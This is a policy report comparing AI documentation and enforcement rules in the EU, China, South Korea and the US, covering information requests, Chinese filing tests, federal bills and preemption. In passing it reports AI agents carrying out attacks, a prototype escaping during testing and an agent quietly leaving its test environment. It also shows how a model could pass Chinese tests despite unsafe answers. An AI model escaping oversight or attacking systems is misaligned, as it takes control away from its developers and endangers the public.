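A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act, failing to comply with a request for documents, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

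The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed training summary or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak counts more than 30 companies across all the requests, in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had left out some providers because it was already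 in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A company could therefore be absent from the list because it was cooperating, and receiving a request doesn't prove a breach.

If Mondaq's account is correct, the second set is also the best indication of how well providers publish their training summaries. More than 30 companies had no detailed summary a year after the duty began. Some may have had a valid reason, since a company whose models all predate August 2025 has until 2027. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* adds that disclosures have remained vague and that several major developers appear slow to comply. Neither account compares the published summaries with the template, which would show whether the main problem is missing summaries or summaries with too little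 detail.

It is unclear whether companies had to answer the letters, which Mätzler reports were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies can ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems (products built on models), although they can be fined for a misleading reply. A recipient might argue that the same applies to requests about models.

The claim looks weak. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a model provider "shall supply the information requested", with no separate category for simple requests. The provision on fines covers failure to comply. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had also announced beforehand that requests "will become mandatory" in August. Mondaq itself calls the requests to model providers legally binding.

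In September, when a journalist asked about the attacks by OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A recall would be a serious threat to a company that sells a model to millions of Europeans, but it would not help with a prototype that escapes during testing, because there is no product to recall.

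On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Judging by the early enforcement of EU data protection and cybersecurity law, Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

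The AI Office also relies on tips. Engineers, contractors and other people with a professional connection to a provider can report it anonymously in any EU language. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't protect contractors. Companies that build on a model can complain that its provider hasn't given them the required information. But the public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so an author who believes a training summary is incomplete can't use it.

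Staffing may limit enforcement more than anything else. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reports. They have help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A group of that size can manage reading the files of several dozen companies, but testing many frontier models in depth would be much harder.

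The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, appears to have left the documentation duties intact. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to Article 53 or Article 91. The best-known amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect premises when it investigates those systems.

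### What developers on Hugging Face write about the Act

The first requests went to a few dozen companies, but the Act can also apply to much smaller developers, many of whom share their work on Hugging Face. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) examined how often people on the site mention the Act and what they write about it. They collected about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and over 70 million notes describing file changes from all the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its powers.

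A search of this material for the Act's name, abbreviation and official number returned 3,332 matches. Two people independently sorted the matches into categories and agreed on 96 percent of them. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English. Many came up because "aia", an abbreviation for the Act, is also the code for the Arosi language.

Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a few sentences at most. Some owners wrote that their model complied, but rarely explained how, and others wrote that compliance was the user's responsibility. Nine cards claimed that the Act didn't apply, and one of them treated the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 operations as a threshold in the Act itself.

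The 41 relevant discussions included 15 allegations that someone had broken the Act. One user made ten of them, and in three cases other users reported that person as a spammer, so these allegations are a poor substitute for enforcement by a regulator. The discussions do contain slight evidence that the Act had a practical effect. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, wrote that it had retired them partly to prepare for the Act.

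The low number of mentions is weak evidence of noncompliance. Many of the models on the site are probably too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose, and a model card can contain everything the Act requires without mentioning it. The study didn't check whether cards contained the required information, and it couldn't cover documents that companies keep on their own websites or give only to customers.

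Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some owners stay silent because they rely on the open-source exemption. Many may be mistaken, because a model isn't open-source under the Act just because it is on Hugging Face. It also needs a suitable licence, and an earlier study that the paper cites found that only 37.8 percent of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form.

One proposal is for Hugging Face to check automatically whether a repository needs documentation and to offer templates for it. Software could easily detect a missing licence or training summary. Deciding whether the Act covers a model would be harder, because the owner would first have to disclose how much computing power was used to train it.

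## China's filing before release and South Korea's AI Basic Act

In the European Union, officials usually ask for a model's documents after it is on sale. China requires them before launch for chatbots and other generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The provider sends its documents to the state, officials test the service, and the provider then receives the filing number it needs to launch. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies also send safety documents to the government, but they don't have to wait for an answer before launching.

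### Which Chinese services must file

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the basic rules with six other government bodies in July 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces them in English. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They set no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a start-up's chatbot can fall under the same rules as one from Alibaba.

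Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before offering generative AI to the public.

It is hard to determine how much the final wording narrows the duty. *外资企业大模型落地中国*, a guide for foreign companies by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), explains that the test depends on whether people can use the service to publish, spread or discuss information, and whether it could organise them to act. A chatbot that is open to the public and has a button for sharing answers probably qualifies. A tool that only a company's employees can use falls outside the Interim Measures, because the company doesn't offer it to the public. But the Measures don't define "public", and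 lawyers disagree about whether standard products sold to many business customers are offered to the public.

The Measures also don't explicitly require a provider to wait for approval. The algorithm-filing rules they refer to give a provider ten working days after launch to file, while separate rules generally require a security assessment report before a new service goes online. Companies now follow a procedure known as large-model filing, which is much closer to a licence than either text suggests. It rests heavily on administrative practice, which officials can change more easily than a statute.

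### What the file contains

The city of Guangzhou's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the documents a provider files. The provider describes the service, its algorithm, its training data and its content moderation system. It also submits a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff followed when labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Finally, it gives officials two kinds of test account, one with the extra content filters on and one with them off. The second kind lets officials see what the model itself produces, which none of the American laws requires a developer to show officials.

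A national standard that took effect in November 2025 explains how to carry out the assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among the standard's drafters. The "GB/T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

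The standard is particularly detailed on training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. It needs licences for open-source datasets, contracts for purchased data and collection records for data it gathers itself. It must also follow websites' instructions to crawlers and obtain consent for personal information. A Chinese assessor is supposed to check a sample of the records, whereas California's AB 2013 requires developers to summarise where their data came from.

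The standard then sets numerical tests:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions for people and 1,000 for software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
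| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

The test in the last row is meant to stop a model from passing by refusing every sensitive question. Its question bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that deflects every question about Chinese politics should fail.

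These percentages are far more precise than anything in SB 53, but they can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the model gave an unacceptable answer to all 25 and passed everything else, its score would be

(1,000 − 25) ÷ 1,000 = 97.5 percent

which is comfortably above the pass mark. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. With the minimum of 20 such questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered all of them would still refuse 96 percent. Officials can ask for changes anyway, but the standard has no separate pass mark for the most dangerous subjects.

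### Apple Intelligence goes through the process

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, needed a filing before Apple could offer it in China. Apple applied through a subsidiary in Shanghai. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the applicant is always a company in mainland China, even when the parent is foreign, and the Interim Measures let the state block services from abroad that don't comply. According to the Guangzhou guide, an application goes through these steps:

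1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province or province-level city and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses the service, writes its report and sets up the test accounts.
3. The local office reviews the papers and tests the service. If it is dissatisfied, the company must revise the papers or adjust the model and submit them again.
4. The national administration reviews the papers a second time and carries out its own technical review.
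5. If the service passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to file again.

The guide sets no time limit for either review. Apple Intelligence completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). Its filing number, Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057, appears to contain the date 16 June 2025. If Apple's application entered the system that day, clearance took nearly 13 months, though the digits may mean something else.

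On 29 September, Apple's new Chinese regulatory records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models included that number and the numbers of two Alibaba models. Alibaba has said its Qwen model will supply some of the features. In mid-October, IT之家 still described the launch as a future event, so the filing was apparently not the last obstacle.

Apple's original clearance was for phones. According to a headline from 9 November beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops. So a Chinese filing covers a particular use of a model, whereas one transparency report under SB 53 covers a model wherever the developer offers it.

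The public learns little from this process. The July announcement listed the service's name, the company, the date and the intended use, "Apple phones". The state keeps the security assessment, test questions and scores private. The national standard requires the provider to tell users roughly what a short model card would, without the test results: whom the service suits, what its limitations are and, in summary, which models and algorithms it uses.

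### Registration for apps and the position of open weights

Many companies build on a model that someone else has filed. These companies register with the local cyberspace office and don't have to submit a security assessment report. Mercedes-Benz built its in-car assistant on a filed ByteDance model, while Siemens filed its own model in December 2025. Every app already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses.

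The administration's latest count, in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or features as of 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The number of filed services grew by about 50 a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. These are counts of services, and the number of models or companies may be quite different, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

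The Interim Measures regulate services and don't mention open-weight models. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public. On the most natural reading, a laboratory can publish a model's weights without filing, and the duty to file begins when somebody uses them to run a public service in China. SB 53 and the AI Act, by contrast, treat the release of the weights itself as a trigger. Chinese laboratories have published some of the world's most capable open-weight models, so this is a large gap if the purpose is to catch dangerous capabilities before release, though a much smaller one if it is to control what the Chinese public reads.

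Chinese authorities look for services that skipped the filing process. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models, among other abuses. In Shanghai, officials had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning faces and voices without permission. By June 2025 the city's platforms had deleted more than 820,000 items and taken down over 2,700 AI agents, though these totals don't show how many products were merely unfiled. Local penalties have mostly concerned content and filing. Where no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures allow authorities to issue warnings and order corrections, then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

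### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine.

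The minimum numbers of test questions show the priorities. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14:

(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 850 + 280 = 1,130 questions

Three quarters of these required questions therefore concern core values or discrimination. The provider can distribute the bank's remaining 870 questions as it likes.

None of the 31 headings matches the risks in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model explained how to make a nerve agent, an assessor could probably count the answer as promoting terrorism or endangering health. But the test would record one bad answer among a thousand, without measuring whether the model could guide a novice through the whole process. No heading covers carrying out cyberattacks without human oversight or evading the developer's control. Providers must check models for backdoors,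 which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but a model can escape its developer's control without one.

Rules on emergencies have a similar emphasis. Guidance from September 2025, summarised by Mondaq, lists serious violations of core values and large data leaks as examples of major incidents. Providers must report such incidents to the authorities immediately if they recur often enough, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. Under these criteria, a chatbot's political statements could be treated as more urgent than an agent quietly escaping its test environment.

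Chinese authorities do recognise wider dangers. In September 2026 the national committee on cybersecurity standards published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a separate scheme for managing the risks of AI agents from design to retirement. The framework isn't binding. The Chinese tests do cover discrimination and privacy, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

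### South Korea: safety results without clearance

Compared with China, South Korea chose risks closer to California's and a much weaker form of supervision. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists South Korea's AI Basic Act among the legal developments of January 2026. The safety duties in Article 32 apply to AI systems above a training-compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 53. A company can calculate whether a system exceeds that threshold, but the decree also sets conditions that require judgement. The system must use the most advanced technology and be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously.

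A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The act doesn't require the company to publish the results or get the minister's approval before release. Under separate rules, operators of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending must keep documents showing what they did to make those systems safe.

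Foreign companies without an address or office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if they meet any of three thresholds set by the decree: annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results on the company's behalf, so the ministry doesn't have to seek them from an office abroad.

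The maximum fine is very small, at 30 million won (about $20,000). It applies to three offences: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A company that fails to submit its safety results can therefore be fined only if the ministry orders it to comply and it refuses. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines could come in late January 2027 at the earliest.

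### What officials gain by looking first

Requiring clearance before release mainly gives regulators bargaining power. A company that wants to launch will answer questions and fix its model quickly, because it loses customers with each week of delay. A South Korean official who finds a poor risk assessment has to pursue a company whose product may already have millions of users. Chinese officials can also check a written report against the service itself. An unfiltered test account would have been useful to California's regulators in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

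Testing before release can also change what companies do about catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those developers acted without waiting for a regulator. The case for clearance rests largely on less careful companies, which might not do the same.

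Defenders of the Chinese system can fairly say it hasn't stopped the industry. The Interim Measures call for equal weight on development and security, the final text covers fewer services than the draft did, and most small apps can register instead of undergoing a full assessment. Filings are rising, and more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color. Article 19 forbids officials from leaking trade secrets, so a company like xAI would have less reason to object to a filing in China than to California's published summaries.

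But the growth figures count only the services that passed, and leave out those that officials rejected, that companies withdrew or that are still waiting. A firm can't plan a launch around a review with no deadline, and the delay hurts a start-up with six months of cash much more than it hurts Apple. The standard also leaves it to providers to reassess their own models after important updates, so the version people use may soon differ from the one officials tested. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new versions so quickly.

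Secrecy is a drawback in both countries because outside researchers cannot discover whether a Chinese assessor used easy questions or the South Korean ministry accepted a company's thin risk assessment. Under SB 53, critics could at least compare OpenAI's published framework with its system card.

The most serious objection to the Chinese system is how much discretion it gives officials. They decide whether a service can influence public opinion, whether a provider has mixed foreign and domestic training data "reasonably", and what counts as harming the national image. A company that disagrees has a strong incentive to give in, because it can't launch without a filing number. Officials could use this power to hold back a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, but they also use it to hold back models whose answers about Chinese history are too free. A democratic government could adopt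 the test accounts and the review before launch without the list of forbidden opinions. It would need to write the grounds for refusal into law, set a deadline for the decision and let companies appeal to a court.

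## Federal proposals and the effort to displace state laws

The United States has no national counterpart to the Chinese or South Korean rules. No federal statute requires AI developers in general to document a model before release, so their duties come from the states. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would change this, and the most detailed of them would also stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing much of their frontier-model laws. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws without waiting for Congress. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

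### Bills that would require documents

Representative Adam Schiff introduced the oldest of these proposals, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, in April 2024. It would have required developers to notify the Register of Copyrights of every copyrighted work in a system's training data. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog on AI and copyright, the notice would have been due 30 days before a new model's release, or within 30 days of the law taking effect for existing models. Penalties would have started at $5,000, with no maximum. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

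Schiff, by then a senator, returned to the idea with Republican John Curtis in the U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), known as the CLEAR Act. Developers would again have to give notice 30 days before release, including a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work", according to Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026). IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026) reports that copyright owners could sue a developer that left their works out of the notice.

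An illustrator could learn far more from such a notice than from the summaries that companies post under California's AB 2013. But a developer that copied trillions of words from the web would struggle to compile one. Even a list limited to works registered with the Copyright Office would be hard to produce, because web pages seldom show whether their contents are registered.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest to the original idea of a model card. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in March 2026. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, a year to write rules on what developers must disclose before commercial deployment and throughout a model's life. The rules would apply 90 days later. Developers would describe the model's training data,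 intended purposes, limitations, scores on standard tests and the computing power used. They would also explain the model's precautions in twelve sensitive areas, including biological weapons, medical questions, loans and hiring. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) pointed to how people are affected when models inform decisions about health, credit and housing. SB 53 does not cover most of these effects because the harm happens to one person at a time.

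The bill covers a company whose model meets any one of four tests:

- strong performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights;
- more than 10 million monthly users;
- more than 10 million monthly downloads;
- more than 10^26 training operations.

A popular chatbot trained with a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold would therefore need documentation. A system card could satisfy some or all of the rules. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the phrase. It lets companies redact information to protect security or comply with federal law, but not to protect trade secrets, so xAI's objection to AB 2013 would probably come up again.

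### The FRONTIER Act

Federal bills on frontier models have moved closer to the state laws over time. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from deploying the most advanced models until they took part in a federal testing programme and gave the Department of Energy the information it requested. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Because the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, they split it up and introduced the part on frontier models in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

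Much of the bill comes from SB 53, including the transparency report and the framework for large developers. But it repairs several weaknesses of the Californian law:

- A developer counts as large if, over three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and took in more than $50 million. This would catch some well-funded companies that SB 53's revenue test misses, but not one with no sales at all.
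- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and decide what counts as a substantial modification.
- The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of any document that a company publishes with redactions.
- Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed independent verification organization to assess whether the framework is good enough, with a report at least every six months.
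- Developers would report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

The penalty is $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day counts separately and smaller frontier developers are liable too. A developer that published its report 30 days late could owe

30 × $1 million = $30 million.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements. It bans only inaccuracies that a developer knowingly makes in the transparency report, whereas SB 53's ban also covers blog posts and interviews. The bill also, oddly, requires smaller developers to report the risk assessments they made under their framework without requiring them to have a framework.

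The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. A developer could still release a model without prior approval.

| Bill | Document | When it is due | Who can act on a breach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (2024) | Notice of copyrighted works | 30 days before public release | Federal civil penalty | Expired |
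| CLEAR Act (2026) | Summary of each copyrighted work | 30 days before commercial release | Copyright owners, among others | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (2026) | Broad model documentation, partly public | Before commercial deployment | FTC | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Transparency report; framework and audit for large developers | Report before or at deployment | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

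LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act before two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any of the three 2026 bills that Congress does not pass by early January will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

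### What Congress would take away from the states

A federal law that overrides a state law is said to preempt it. Congress can do this explicitly, but its first serious attempt to do so for AI failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The June 2026 draft was narrower. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Saxena reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggests the wording could also reach the three frontier-model laws. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, warning of "a patchwork of fifty different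 state laws." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act has no three-year limit, but it covers fewer subjects. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. A state would have only a weak argument that a law already in force, such as SB 53, imposes nothing "new". The ban on enforcement would achieve little if it spared existing laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets.

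The table applies section 9, as introduced, to the main state provisions.

| State provision | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports and frameworks in all three states | Displaced |
| Incident reporting in all three states | Displaced |
| Illinois's annual audits | Displaced |
| California's register of AI auditors | Mostly survives, because it regulates auditors |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Probably survives, because it isn't one of the three subjects |
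| AB 2013's training-data summaries | Probably survive, because they seldom concern catastrophic risk |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Probably survives, because it relies on laws that apply to every business |

State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal incident reports and then sue developers under the federal act, although a case brought by the US Attorney General would take priority.

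On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would instead use "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text isn't available yet. Much depends on whether courts would compare whole laws or individual provisions. California's 15-day deadline for incidents is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its ban on false statements is stronger than the July bill's. If courts compared whole laws, they would have to decide which difference mattered more. If they compared provisions, developers would still have to follow the mixture of state and federal rules that preemption was supposed to prevent.

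The November 2026 elections improved the chances of Trahan's version but don't guarantee it. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

SB 53 allows California to let developers report incidents under a comparable federal standard instead of the state's own. A developer that chooses this option breaks California law if it doesn't meet the federal standard. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, could become such a standard. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a seven-day deadline for reports to the Department of Commerce, which would also choose the models covered. The option doesn't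 cover transparency reports, so developers would still have to publish those.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject, so the legislature evidently saw some merit in the argument against a patchwork of rules.

### Executive Order 14365

A president can't repeal state laws, but Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to weaken state AI laws by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two of them, a litigation task force and a funding condition. The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list was to include any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment,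 so documentation laws were obvious candidates.

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group of Justice Department lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It can ask a federal court to block a state law, but it has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The state can keep enforcing the law until a court agrees.

Inclusion on the list has no legal effect by itself. The task force can use the list to decide where to look, and inclusion serves as a warning to a state that it may lose federal money. Under the funding condition, states with onerous laws are ineligible for the part of BEAD, a federal programme for expanding broadband, that isn't needed to build networks. A state that loses this money can still enforce its law. It could also sue, arguing that Congress controls federal spending and never approved the condition.

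In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. Even if it did, the preemption argument would be hard to use against SB 53, because a duty to publish accurate test results doesn't obviously conflict with the FTC's main task of preventing companies from deceiving their customers.

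Pressure may have done more to displace state laws than these legal theories. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. The suits may have contributed, though Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to make large developers publish safety plans. A White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

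California's laws have so far held up better. AB 2013 remains in force despite a private suit by xAI. Broadband Breakfast's account of the administration's efforts up to late November mentions the Colorado case but no federal suit over SB 53 or AB 2013. This is only weak evidence that there was no such suit, because the account is short and isn't a list of every case.

### Whether one state can set the terms for everyone

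The task force could use an argument that doesn't depend on any federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress hasn't acted. Developers usually release a model across the whole country at once. Opponents can therefore argue that by requiring a report before release, California in effect regulates releases in Texas and Ohio, whose residents can't vote in California.

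The Supreme Court dealt with a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in those states would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that general rule. Many state laws change what companies do in other states, and the doctrine mainly targets laws that favour local businesses over outsiders.

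SB 53 doesn't do that, and several of the developers it burdens most are Californian. Making the report public adds little to the objection, because a page on a public website doesn't restrict what a Texan may buy or what a developer may sell to him, and it costs the same to write however many people read it. The pork producers faced the expense of rebuilding barns, whereas a developer that already publishes a system card has to add very little.

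But SB 53 is more open to challenge in one respect than the pork law, which applied to sales in California. SB 53's definitions don't mention California, so a literal reading would require a report from a Texan company that offered its model only to Texans. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court did not approve of states directly regulating transactions that have no connection with them. A court could avoid this problem by requiring some link to the state, as AB 2013 and the RAISE Act already do.

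*Ross* also left open a challenge based on the burden a state law places on interstate commerce. The producers argued that this burden far outweighed any local benefit, and they lost on this point by only five votes to four. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, but one of the five believed that judges can't weigh such a burden against a moral benefit. A developer could try the same argument with evidence of delayed launches or contradictory state rules. It would be difficult to make against requirements to publish reports, because one system card can supply what all three states require. It would be much easier to make against the shutdown orders that California's experts recommended in November, since switching off a model would normally cut off customers in every state.

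### The administration, the companies and the states

The administration's March 2026 legislative framework calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration objects more to state regulation than to government involvement. In June, Trump asked developers to let federal agencies review advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. This review is voluntary, and it gives officials access to a model but does not produce a public document. The same month, the administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public, then lifted the controls a few weeks later (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

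On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. The reported commitments concern internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could improve the records a company keeps, but none commits a company to publishing anything about a model before release, and no court can enforce them.

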